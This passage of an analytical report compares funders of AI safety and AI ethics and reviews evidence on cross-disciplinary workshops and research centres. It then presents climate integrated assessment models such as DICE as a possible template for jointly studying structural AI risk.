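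On the other side, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network and Mozilla, formed the Humanity AI coalition in 2025 and promised $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety alone in 2025. The foundations could afford more, since Ford by itself has an endowment of $16 billion.

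Each foundation makes some of these grants itself, and the rest come from a shared fund. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the fund's first grants. Ten organisations, including DAIR and the AI Now Institute, received $500,000 each. Another $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in libraries as a first step towards giving communities a voice in how AI is used.

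The table compares funding terms. The terms for Coefficient Giving's smaller programmes come from *Request for Proposals*, *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* and UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. The others come from Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), SFF, and Vota's *Apply Now* (2026), which describes a Mozilla programme for software that supports democracy.

| Programme | Total | Typical grant | Timing |
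|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $157 million in 2025 | Under $800,000 on average | Not given |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | Not given | $200,000 to $2 million a year | First reply within three weeks; lasts one or two years |
| Coefficient Giving, training and field-building | No fixed sum | About $300,000 on average | Most decisions within three months |
| SFF, 2025 round | $34.33 million | Median of about $240,000 | Rounds take six to eight months |
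| Humanity AI, open call | $10 million | $75,000 to $1 million | Lasts up to three years |
| Mozilla, democracy incubator | $500,000 | $50,000, with a possible $250,000 later | Lasts one year |

SFF also offers smaller "speculation grants", which usually arrive within a month of approval. Individuals have more options on the safety side. Coefficient Giving accepts applications from them, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a fund that gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Humanity AI, like SFF, requires individuals to find a charity to sponsor them.

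### Ranking problems or backing communities

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by three criteria, defined in *Cause Selection*. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention the problem gets from others, especially large donors. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress.

Neglectedness matters because the first grants in a field usually achieve more than later ones. If each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of progress, an extra dollar achieves ten times as much in a field with $10 million a year as in an equally important and tractable field with $100 million. Coefficient Giving tries to move money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each.

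The main argument for this method is that donors otherwise support whatever is familiar. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the example of someone who funds education because of an inspiring teacher. An article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares a donor's existing programmes to a streetlight under which the donor looks for lost keys.

AI scores well partly because Coefficient Giving thinks it could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years. A critic who thinks the chance is a hundred times smaller could use the same three criteria and rank AI far lower. *Evaluation frameworks*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that people apply the criteria too often, because they usually choose between projects rather than causes. A poor project in a neglected field may achieve less than a good one in a crowded field.

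Humanity AI's partners focus first on who makes decisions about AI. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions "to a handful of companies and leaders within them". Humanity AI calls a project community-led when the people most affected define the goals, shape the approach and drive the work. The Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* says these people "often hold the clearest vision" of a fairer future.

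This is partly a claim about knowledge, since a warehouse worker may notice a harm that a programme officer would miss. It is also about authority, and is close to Lazar's view that the right to govern has to come from the people governed.

The coalition's first grants went mostly to established organisations that could already influence public debate. Such an organisation can respond to harms that nobody foresaw when it applied for funding. Safety funders also value this flexibility. Almost all of SFF's recommendations in 2025 were for general support, which recipients can spend as they choose.

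### One proposal, two applications

Suppose that a political scientist, an economist and a computer scientist want to follow 40 American cities for five years, at a cost of $3 million, to find out whether cities that adopt AI come to depend less on their residents. Each year they would record how much revenue comes from residents' work and spending, how many people the city employs, and how often the council changes a plan after residents object. They would compare early adopters with similar cities that adopt it later. The study would test one claim in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that governments listen less to people they need less.

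Coefficient Giving's staff would probably find the subject neglected, and important if the argument is right. They might doubt that the results would apply to national governments, because cities have no armies and their residents can move away. They would also want a theory of change, an account of who would use the findings and what those users would do differently.

The length would be a bigger problem. Suppose the findings are useful only if they arrive before governments make their main decisions about AI, and there is a 15 per cent chance each year that those decisions are made. A five-year study would have a 44 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a two-year study 72 per cent. If people learned 60 per cent as much from the shorter study, the two would be worth about the same. The shorter study would be worth almost twice as much if the yearly chance were 30 per cent, and the longer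 one would be worth over 40 per cent more if it were 5 per cent.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in March 2026 that continued fast progress in AI "increasingly looks to me like the default path". His staff might therefore offer two years of funding and then decide whether to continue.

SFF might be more receptive. In 2025 it recommended $706,000 for ACS Research, Kulveit's group. But $3 million is more than it recommended for anyone that year. Its evaluators also change from round to round, and past recipients have to apply again, so the team couldn't count on five years of support.

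Humanity AI would reject the proposal as written under its open call, which closes on 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). The call excludes research-only projects and pays at most $1 million over three years. It covers education, labour and culture but not democracy, although democracy is one of the coalition's wider priorities. A more fundamental problem is that the researchers chose the question themselves.

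They could let a coalition of city workers' unions lead, studying automation in city jobs and using the findings to bargain for rules on AI. That would probably fit the funding call, but it would change the study. The unions would want to study cities where members' jobs are at risk, while a fair comparison also needs cities where little has changed. They would also have an interest in finding harm. Settling the measures and the list of cities before collecting data would reduce both problems.

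The researchers might do better to ask a safety funder to pay for the data, and a justice foundation to pay residents and workers for helping to decide what to measure. Ford or Omidyar could pay them through their own programmes, which don't have to follow the open call's rules.

### Dependence on donors and evidence of results

The strongest argument for the safety funders' method is that it finds projects before they look impressive. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a side project by students linked to Stanford. The project became MATS, which began with five fellows and now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its former scholars work full-time in AI safety and security. This shows that the field grew but doesn't show that AI became safer, and some of those scholars might have joined the field without MATS.

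The most serious criticism of this culture is that it depends on a few technology fortunes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million in grants that year, some of it to AI safety. Good Ventures still supplies nearly four-fifths of Coefficient Giving's money, and Tallinn is SFF's main funder. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested early in Anthropic, so Anthropic's success could fund criticism of the company or make the donors less keen on such criticism.

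Both funders are looking for other donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double the amount the year before. SFF promises some recipients extra money for each dollar they raise elsewhere. Berger expects many of the new donors to come from the AI boom, which would spread control among more people but tie the field's income more closely to the AI industry.

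Technology money also funds the other side. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard, Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus, and Mozilla gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays for search traffic from the Firefox browser. Humanity AI is less exposed mainly because ten separate boards contribute, so no single donor can end it.

Critics also accuse the safety funders of deciding from above what the world needs. Berger himself warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for taking applications from anyone, because this turns up projects that no funder would have thought to request. But open applications don't give affected people any control over who gets the money.

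Critics of the justice foundations complain more about weak measures of results. One of Humanity AI's first grants is "to reimagine how people remember through art, technology and collective power". The announcement doesn't make clear what would count as failure, though the grant agreement may be more precise. It is also odd that the Council on Foreign Relations, a large think tank, got the same $500,000 as DAIR, which is tiny by comparison. Someone at Coefficient Giving would ask what each would do with the last $100,000 of its grant. But equal grants avoid making allies compete with each other.

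Political results are also hard to measure by any method. If a city stops using facial recognition after five groups campaign against it, nobody can tell how much each group contributed. Safety funders have a similar problem because nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

### Funders that cross the line

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made one of the most direct attempts to bring the two cultures together. In 2024 it added separate panels of evaluators for freedom and fairness, according to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026). Each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the money he lets each evaluator direct. Software combines the estimates into recommendations, which Tallinn can adjust.

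In the 2025 round, the fairness evaluators were Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher. SFF had expected the fairness and freedom panels to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The freedom panel recommended $13.99 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million.

The fairness panel's largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, a well-known organisation in AI safety. It also recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell, which nobody else backed. It recommended nothing for Kulveit's group, which got nearly all its money from the freedom panel.

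SFF doesn't explain why the fairness total was so low. The panel may have found few strong applications, or Tallinn's estimates may have given the panel's judgement less weight. Applications that asked to be considered on fairness still received $14.31 million, mostly on other evaluators' recommendations, but applicants only had to tick a box to make that request.

Other programmes cross the line in narrower ways:

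- The UK AI Security Institute, with the country's research councils, offered £4 million in 2024 for about 20 projects on systemic safety, meaning the safety of the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The study of cities would fit well, but the limit of £200,000 per project would pay for only a small part of it.
- AI2050, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy launched with $125 million in 2022, supports individual researchers. Its first fellows included the AI safety researcher Stuart Russell, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the philosopher John Tasioulas. They don't have to work together.
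- The Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million in 2024 for work against concentration of power through AI.
- Coefficient Giving planned to spend $10 million to $30 million on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).
- The OpenAI Foundation has a $50 million fund for American charities, which fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026) describes. It supports groups that use AI, so residents who want their city to stop using it would have to look elsewhere.

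### Whether money keeps the fields apart

AI safety and AI ethics were already distinct fields when large grants began. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and researchers on fairness in machine learning held their first workshop. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, and in 2017 Omidyar Network and others put $27 million into a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Grants therefore probably didn't create the division but may have widened it. Someone who gets a stipend, a mentor and peers through MATS has less need to look for colleagues at FAccT.

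SFF's 2025 round offers a little evidence that people from the two fields can agree on which projects to fund. Of the 21 projects that the fairness panel supported, 18 also received support from other evaluators. But all the applicants had chosen to approach a funder known for AI safety, so the evaluators never judged the many ethics organisations that didn't apply.

Neither the dates nor the SFF results can separate cause from effect. A better test would follow researchers who narrowly won or missed a grant from a cross-field programme, such as the British one. If the winners later wrote more papers with people from the other field than those who missed out, money would be part of the explanation. If both groups did so equally often, the grants would mostly be going to people who would have collaborated anyway.

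The jump in Coefficient Giving's safety grants in 2025 could provide a second test. If that money separates the fields, the share of papers that recipients write with ethics researchers should fall more than it does among similar researchers who got no grant. Roytburg and Miller's data end in 2025, too early to show such a change, but their method of tracing co-authors would work on later papers.

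## Joint workshops and centres, and what makes collaboration work

Researchers from different fields have to meet before they can apply for a joint grant. Roytburg and Miller, among others, have called for shared venues for AI safety and AI ethics researchers, and organisers have held several such events since 2023. Team science, the empirical study of how research teams form, work and succeed, gives some idea of what these meetings can achieve, though hardly any of its evidence comes from AI research.

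### What happens when researchers meet

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new uses of medical imaging and held three evening events for people who wanted to apply. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used the events for *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigning the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. Each participant had a poster that set out a research question, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed. People spent 90 minutes walking round and discussing the posters. Afterwards everyone received a booklet of all the posters, so the main difference between pairs of participants was whether they had been able to talk.

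Of the pairs who shared a room, 0.28 per cent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16 per cent of pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms. That is an increase of about 75 per cent, but it is based on very few people. Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would probably have done so anyway. The true effect could be close to zero or more than a doubling.

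The meetings seem to have helped only people who already worked in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology. The article's tables imply that about 0.14 per cent of pairs from different areas applied together, whether or not they had shared a room. But sharing a room helped pairs that combined an imaging specialist with a clinician about as much as it helped other pairs. These comparisons are rough because there were so few applications, but they suggest that working on the same problem matters more than having the same training.

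Having published together before mattered far more than a new conversation. Only about 40 of the 26,664 possible pairs had done so, and six of those 40 applied together. Two-thirds of all applications included just one person from the events, so most participants found their partners elsewhere. This doesn't prove that a first joint paper causes a second, because people who have published together may simply suit each other.

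*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical symposium, using wearable badges to record who interacted with whom. It found that scientists learned more from each other and collaborated better when they had some interests in common, but that people in the same field might see each other as competitors. A political scientist and a computer scientist who both study automated policing would be a promising pair by this standard.

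### What happens after they agree to work together

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that involved more universities produced fewer results, such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Their members also did less to coordinate the work, and a statistical analysis suggested that this explained the poorer results. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing on knowledge were most closely linked to success.

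The same two researchers had earlier studied 62 projects, and NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* reproduces their summary. Projects led by people from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as those led by people from few. This is encouraging for collaboration between machine learning and sociology, although the disciplines in those projects may have been closer to each other. Projects spread over many universities did worse, and bringing people together in person helped only slightly. Neither study was an experiment, so able teams may have been good at both coordination and research.

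The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) lists seven features that make joint research harder, including large teams, distance between members, and the lack of a common vocabulary. It recommends that funders require a collaboration plan with every team proposal. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) recommends that teams develop a shared language, write a charter and regularly discuss what has gone well or badly, but it acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from teams outside science. Few funders pay for studies of science teams, and the 2025 report notes that scientists are often reluctant to take part in such studies, perhaps because they are busy or doubt the value of surveys and interviews.

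### Cooperation without agreement

The idea of a trading zone, which the historian of physics Peter Galison took from anthropology, helps explain how people can work together while they still disagree about fundamentals. Two peoples can agree on a rate of exchange even if the goods mean completely different things to each of them. Galison argued that theorists and experimenters in physics can similarly agree on which particle left a particular track in a photographic emulsion without agreeing on the theory behind it. At first they need only a simplified jargon, but this may grow into a full language in which they can train students.

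The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea of boundary objects in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum depended on amateur naturalists, trappers and professional biologists, who had different aims. A trapper might want to be paid for an animal, while a biologist wanted to know how its species had adapted to its environment. Standard methods for preserving specimens and recording where they came from made the same specimens useful to both. A boundary object has to be definite enough for everyone to recognise and flexible enough for each group to use in its own way. Complexity scientists and fairness researchers could use a shared record of which hospitals use which triage model as a boundary object, without first agreeing on whether the harm is a "systemic risk".

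### Five conditions for joint work

Taken together, this research suggests that a meeting is more likely to produce joint work under five conditions:

1. The participants study the same problem, even if they use different methods.
2. They have something to work on that each field can use, such as a dataset, a simulation or a draft.
3. They can apply for a grant or meet a deadline soon afterwards.
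4. Somebody divides up the tasks and makes sure that results reach everyone.
5. The same people meet again.

The evidence for these conditions varies. The evidence that a common problem helps comes from a small part of a randomised experiment. The evidence for dividing up tasks and for repeated contact is correlational, and the evidence for a common object comes mainly from historical studies. Everyone in the Harvard experiment had a chance of getting a grant, so it can't show how much the money mattered.

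All five conditions can be tested. For example, organisers could offer small joint grants after a randomly chosen half of their events and, two years later, count the papers by new pairs of co-authors from different fields. If the events with grants led to no more of these papers than the others, the condition about grants would look doubtful.

### The Stanford workshop and the Kioloa retreat

The workshop on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford, held on 16 and 17 November 2023, is the clearest attempt so far to bring the AI safety and AI ethics communities together. The philosopher Lazar helped organise it. Computer scientists gave most of the talks, and the other speakers included Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, and the political philosopher Iason Gabriel.

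Several talks were about whose values a model should follow. Valenzuela and Harding describe a project by Gabriel and his colleague Nahema Marchal in which focus groups of women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos discussed a model's answers. Researchers then turned the discussions into rules for the model. The audience asked whether a leading AI developer should run such an exercise at all. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, questioned the common method of training on people's ratings because it assumes that their preferences stay the same over time and across situations. Marie-Therese Png, of Oxford, wanted safety frameworks to cover AI companies' reliance on cheap labour in poorer countries. Hadfield-Menell presented the proxy theorem as an argument for including more people.

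The speakers therefore shared a question but used its central word, "alignment", differently. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, used it for an AI system's conformity to the norms of a community. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, also a computer scientist, proposed scoring the alignment of any two entities from 0 to 1, at scales from large molecules to the whole biosphere. By Galison's account, the two could still have worked together if they had shared a task. But most speakers presented projects that already had a team and a method, and listeners can contribute less to a finished paper than to a poster on which the presenter asks for help.

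Two of the projects described at Stanford fit the five conditions better than the workshop did:

- Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher, presented a simulation of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists and machine learning researchers had built it together to compare ways of tracing infections. They had a common problem and a common object, and the pandemic gave them an urgent reason to finish.
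- Irene Solaiman presented a framework for evaluating the social effects of generative AI. It drew on a series of workshops with 30 experts from companies, universities, civil society and government. Its seven categories of technical evaluation include bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of people who moderate content, so specialists in each could contribute to one document.

The workshop's recorded output is a report by Valenzuela and Harding, which Stanford published in July 2024. Both were doctoral students in Stanford's philosophy department, so the report came from one discipline even though the meeting was mixed. They mention no resulting joint paper or grant. Harding later wrote *What Is AI Safety?*, on a question close to the workshop's theme, with Kirk-Giannini, but Kirk-Giannini is also a philosopher, and the workshop may have had nothing to do with it. Participants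 also noted that work on AI safety had largely left out community advocacy groups.

Lazar tried a different format in May 2025, leading a four-day retreat for 21 people at the Australian National University's coastal campus. *Sociotechnical AI Safety Retreat at Kioloa Coastal Campus*, from MINT Lab, which he runs, lists the participants without their disciplines. They included the legal scholar Noam Kolt, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the computer scientist Stephen Casper. Maharaj also attended, so she and Lazar were at both meetings.

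The retreat was better designed for joint work than the Stanford workshop because it was longer and smaller, and its aims included a practical toolkit for researchers new to the field. The participants also worked from one definition of AI safety, as the effort to understand and reduce severe risks from advanced AI, especially systems that act with little human oversight. That is much narrower than the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour, and a scholar of discrimination might reasonably feel that it left her subject out. The MINT Lab says that participants had the chance to start joint papers and long-term projects, but its account lists no papers, authors or dates.

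### The post-AGI workshops

The workshops on life after AGI grew out of an existing collaboration. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit as the organisers of the first one, held in Vancouver in July 2025. All four had already written "Gradual Disempowerment" together. The paper therefore led to the workshops, which fits the Harvard finding about old ties.

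Most of the thirteen speakers in Vancouver came from computer science or AI policy organisations, but a political scientist and a legal scholar also spoke. The legal scholar, Kirthana Singh Khurana, compared the problem of making AI serve the public with that of making companies do so. Someone in the audience suggested studying how companies drift from their shareholders' interests and what people have done to stop it. This was probably the most practical idea for a joint project, because corporate lawyers and AI researchers could both work on a collection of such cases. Tianyi Qiu, of Peking University, presented evidence on how a model's output influences what people write, which then influences later models. Linguists and sociologists could use the same data.

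The format left little time to develop such ideas. In the recordings published by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the two main speakers had 29 and 23 minutes, and the other eleven averaged about seven. Morgan MacInnes, the political scientist who argued that technological competition can erode people's welfare, had 13 minutes for a historical argument that might fill a two-hour seminar. Schaeffer wrote in his notes that he couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes or is clearly wrong". That is one listener's reaction, but it suggests that a social scientist's argument can easily fail to convince a technical audience when there is no time to explain the evidence.

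MacInnes and Liam Patell, who argued against him, did share a problem and had different methods. They could have written down which historical cases would count against each position and examined them together. In the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, one organiser regrets not asking speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. The summary also says that nobody has yet proposed a convincing path on which human interests survive AGI, and that the best plan is still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". It lists the talks and announces another workshop, but mentions no joint project.

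The second workshop was planned for 3 December 2025 in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The announced speakers included Kasirzadeh, Gabriel and, tentatively, the economist Anton Korinek. The organisers also hoped to attract political scientists and historians. They planned small discussion groups and one-to-one conversations, which would have given people more chance to find a common problem than a day of short talks.

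The third workshop was planned for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists talks on statecraft, military instability and a possible pause in AI development. Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution at the London School of Economics, was to speak about how that field relates to alignment. The themes were political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change. These are broad enough to interest almost any social scientist, but two people could attend the same session without having a question in common.

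The speakers changed almost completely each time. Nobody who spoke in Vancouver was on the advance list for San Diego, and only Ajeya Cotra was on the lists for both San Diego and Berkeley, with her place tentative on both. New speakers help a young field grow and keep it open. But with so much turnover, a lawyer and a computer scientist who had a good conversation in July are less likely to continue it in December, unless both return as audience members.

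### Conferences and centres

A call for papers sets a deadline, which most of these workshops lacked. Joint papers could go to the workshop on post-AGI science and society at ICLR 2026 (another machine learning conference) or to the conferences of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). IASEAI's name covers both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller's method could show whether IASEAI brings the two communities together in practice, by counting how many of its papers have authors from both.

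A workshop deadline alone doesn't lead researchers to find co-authors. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a workshop submission, covers economics, politics and culture but has a single author. Sahoo argues that governments preoccupied with visible crises will gradually lose the ability to govern without AI. In his simulation, this loss becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly real ministries lose expertise and whether they ever regain it, which a political scientist could have told him. Casper commented on the paper only after Sahoo had submitted it. Organisers who want joint work could reserve some places for papers whose authors come from different fields.

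Research centres have an advantage over conferences and workshops because their members can meet every week. In the Harvard experiment, sharing a room for an evening increased joint applications, and working at the same hospital was associated with an increase about three times as large. A centre can also pay someone to keep a project organised, which Cummings and Kiesler's results suggest is worth doing.

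Existing centres use these advantages in different ways. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud holds a chair, supported the Vancouver workshop. The MINT Lab helped host the Stanford workshop and ran the retreat at Kioloa. Carnegie Mellon University's Institute for Complex Social Dynamics, which Zollman directs, is well suited to modelling how people and institutions influence each other. A better measure of joint research than the meetings a centre hosts would be the share of its papers co-written by members from two or more departments, compared with the share among the same people before they joined.

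### How the events compare

The table compares the events on the conditions that can be judged from the organisers' accounts. None of those accounts mentions a grant for joint projects, a deadline for joint papers or a plan for dividing up work.

| Event | Fields among speakers or participants | Common problem | Common object | Same people again | Output described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, November 2023 | Mostly computer science, with philosophy and social science | Partly: whose values models should follow | None mentioned | Lazar and Maharaj met again at Kioloa | Report by two philosophy students |
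| Kioloa, May 2025 | Philosophy, law, mathematics, computer science | Yes, but broad: severe risks from advanced AI | Planned toolkit | Long-term projects planned | Plans for joint papers |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Mostly computer science and policy, with political science and law | In the exchange between MacInnes and Patell | None mentioned | No speakers on the next list | Recordings and a summary |
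| San Diego, December 2025 | Computer science, philosophy and possibly economics | Three broad themes | None mentioned | At most one speaker on the next list | Announcement written beforehand |
| Berkeley, May 2026 | Computer science, policy, cultural evolution | Three broad themes | None mentioned | Not yet known when announced | Announcement written beforehand |

At Stanford and Vancouver, the attendance was more mixed than the output. The accounts of both events appeared within months, and a joint paper can take years, so this gap doesn't show that either event failed. Even a successful small meeting might produce nothing that an outsider could count. The 21 people at Kioloa formed 210 possible pairs. If they had teamed up at the same rate as same-room pairs at Harvard, they would have been expected to produce about 0.6 joint applications, and more than half of such retreats would have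 produced none. Kioloa's organisers chose people with related interests and kept them together for four days, so they could hope for a higher rate, but nobody knows how much higher.

Organisers would have to combine results from many of these meetings to find out whether they work. They could keep a list of participants and ask them after one and two years about joint papers, grant applications and projects that fell through. The National Academies also recommend looking at what members learn and whom they get to know, which publication counts don't measure. For example, a computer scientist might learn at a workshop to use a sociologist's term correctly, even if the two never write together.

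When an event has more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could fill the last places by lottery and compare the later work of those who won a place with that of those who didn't.

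## Climate assessment as a model for joint study

Climate researchers have combined disciplines for longer than AI researchers have. Physicists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they need economists to estimate how many tonnes people will emit and what the warming will cost. An integrated assessment model joins these estimates in one set of equations. Researchers studying structural risk from AI could copy this approach, but climate researchers still disagree about how much to trust such models.

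### How DICE works

The economist William Nordhaus, who later looked for signs of an economic singularity, developed the best-known of these models around 1990. DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, extends a standard growth model in which a society gives up some consumption now so that it can consume more later. In DICE, cutting emissions is another investment of this kind. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version, which repeats the same sequence every five years:

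1. Workers and machines produce output.
2. Output causes emissions. In 2020 an extra $1 million of output added about 290 tonnes of carbon dioxide.
3. Emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet. Doubling the pre-industrial amount of carbon dioxide eventually adds about 3 °C.
4. Warming destroys a percentage of output.
5. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, which affects how much they produce in the next period.

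Governments can weaken the link between output and emissions by charging for emissions. Halving emissions would have cost about 1.8 per cent of world output in 2020, and eliminating them about 11 per cent, because the last cuts are the most expensive. Economists use DICE to find the carbon prices that best balance these costs against later damage. In the model, warming by 2100 reaches 3.6 °C under the policies of 2023 and 2.6 °C under those prices.

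The model also gives the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $66 for 2020, so the extra $1 million of output does about $19,000 of damage.

Specialists can contribute to DICE, a model of the climate and the economy, without agreeing on much. Climate scientists estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions causes, and economists estimate the economic damage from that warming. Temperature therefore serves as a boundary object, a concept that each discipline can use in its own way.

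### The damage function

The damage function is the formula that converts warming into lost output. In the 2016 version of DICE, which Nordhaus presented in *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017), the loss is 0.236 per cent of output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. At 3 °C, that is 0.236 × 9, or about 2.1 per cent.

The 2023 version raises the coefficient to 0.3467 and the loss at 3 °C to 3.12 per cent. Of this loss, 1.62 percentage points come from published studies of damage and 1 percentage point comes from a study of climate tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus added the remaining 0.5 on their own judgement, to cover harms that the studies omit.

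Other economists prefer different damage functions. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner reviewed the same kind of studies and found much larger losses. Martin Weitzman thought a squared term gave implausibly low damage at high temperatures. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020), he added a much steeper term in 2012, so that half of output is lost at 6 °C of warming.

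| Damage function | Output lost at 3 °C | Output lost at 6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| DICE, 2023 version | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| Howard and Sterner, as Barrage and Nordhaus apply it | 9% | 36% |
| Weitzman (2012) | 2.9% | 50% |

Weitzman's function and the 2023 version of DICE give almost the same result at 3 °C but differ by a factor of four at 6 °C. Evidence from mild warming therefore can't show which is right. In their earlier working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) put a "warning label" on their formula because they had calibrated it only for warming of 1 to 4 °C.

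The choice of damage function also affects policy. With the standard function, the costs of limiting warming to 2 °C instead of following the 2.6 °C path slightly exceed the benefits. With Howard and Sterner's function, the benefits exceed the costs.

### Criticisms of the climate models

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that their damage functions had no basis in theory or data, and that their precise results created an illusion of knowledge. The evidence behind the 2016 function is thin. Nordhaus and Moffat surveyed the available studies, added 25 per cent for omitted damage, and estimated a loss of 2.04 per cent at 3 °C, plus or minus 2.21, a range from a slight gain to a loss of just over 4 per cent.

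Pindyck also objected to the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A dollar of damage in a hundred years counts as 37 cents today at 1 per cent a year, but less than 1 cent at 5 per cent. In the 2023 version of DICE, the social cost of carbon is $485 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one. Economists can show what follows from each rate, but how much the present generation owes later ones is partly a question for philosophers.

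Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, worried about disasters that are unlikely but enormous. Suppose that each time the harm of a disaster doubles, its chance falls to a quarter. Each larger disaster then adds half as much expected harm as the one before, and the total is only twice the expected harm of the first. But if the chance halves each time the harm doubles, every larger disaster adds as much expected harm as the one before, and the total has no limit. Weitzman argued that people know too little about extreme warming to rule out this kind of result. The same difficulty would affect any model of catastrophe from AI, about which people know even less.

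Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, argue that DICE can't produce an economic collapse however severe the damage. One reason is that warming doesn't affect the rate at which technology improves in the model. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year for a century ends up 7.2 times as large. If warming then destroys half its output, it is still 3.6 times as large as it was at the start. Some economists instead let warming slow growth itself. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to DICE to study AI's effects on the climate, tests a function in which 3 °C of warming lowers annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. After fifty years at that temperature, output would be about 26 per cent lower than without the warming.

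Keen and colleagues also accuse Nordhaus of misreading climate science. Nordhaus cited a 2008 survey led by Timothy Lenton to justify leaving tipping points out of DICE, although the survey warned that several could occur this century. Lenton is a coauthor of the critique, so he is well placed to say what the survey meant. The 2023 version of DICE includes tipping points, but the earlier omission shows that an economist can build a model combining economics and climate science and still misunderstand the climate science.

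A broader complaint is that economics crowded out the other social sciences. Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk studied the references in a major 2001 climate assessment and found that natural science dominated overall and economics dominated the social science. This doesn't prove that economists displaced anyone, since sociologists may have published less on the climate. But DICE leaves out much of what other social scientists study. Its damage estimates rest on studies that generally omit social unrest, and its best policy requires every country to adopt the same carbon price from 2025. Barrage and Nordhaus call such assumptions "highly optimistic". Political scientists could explain why countries refuse, but DICE doesn't model those reasons.

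### Shared pathways and the IPCC

Climate researchers also cooperate without needing a single model. The shared socioeconomic pathways are five stories about how societies might develop this century, with matching figures for population, education and economic growth. In one, countries cooperate on sustainable development, and in another, rivalry leads them to put national security first. The pathways are not forecasts and have no assigned probabilities. Researchers feed them into their own models, so two teams using the same pathway can compare results knowing that they assumed the same population. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, for instance, combines the pathways with three competing damage functions.

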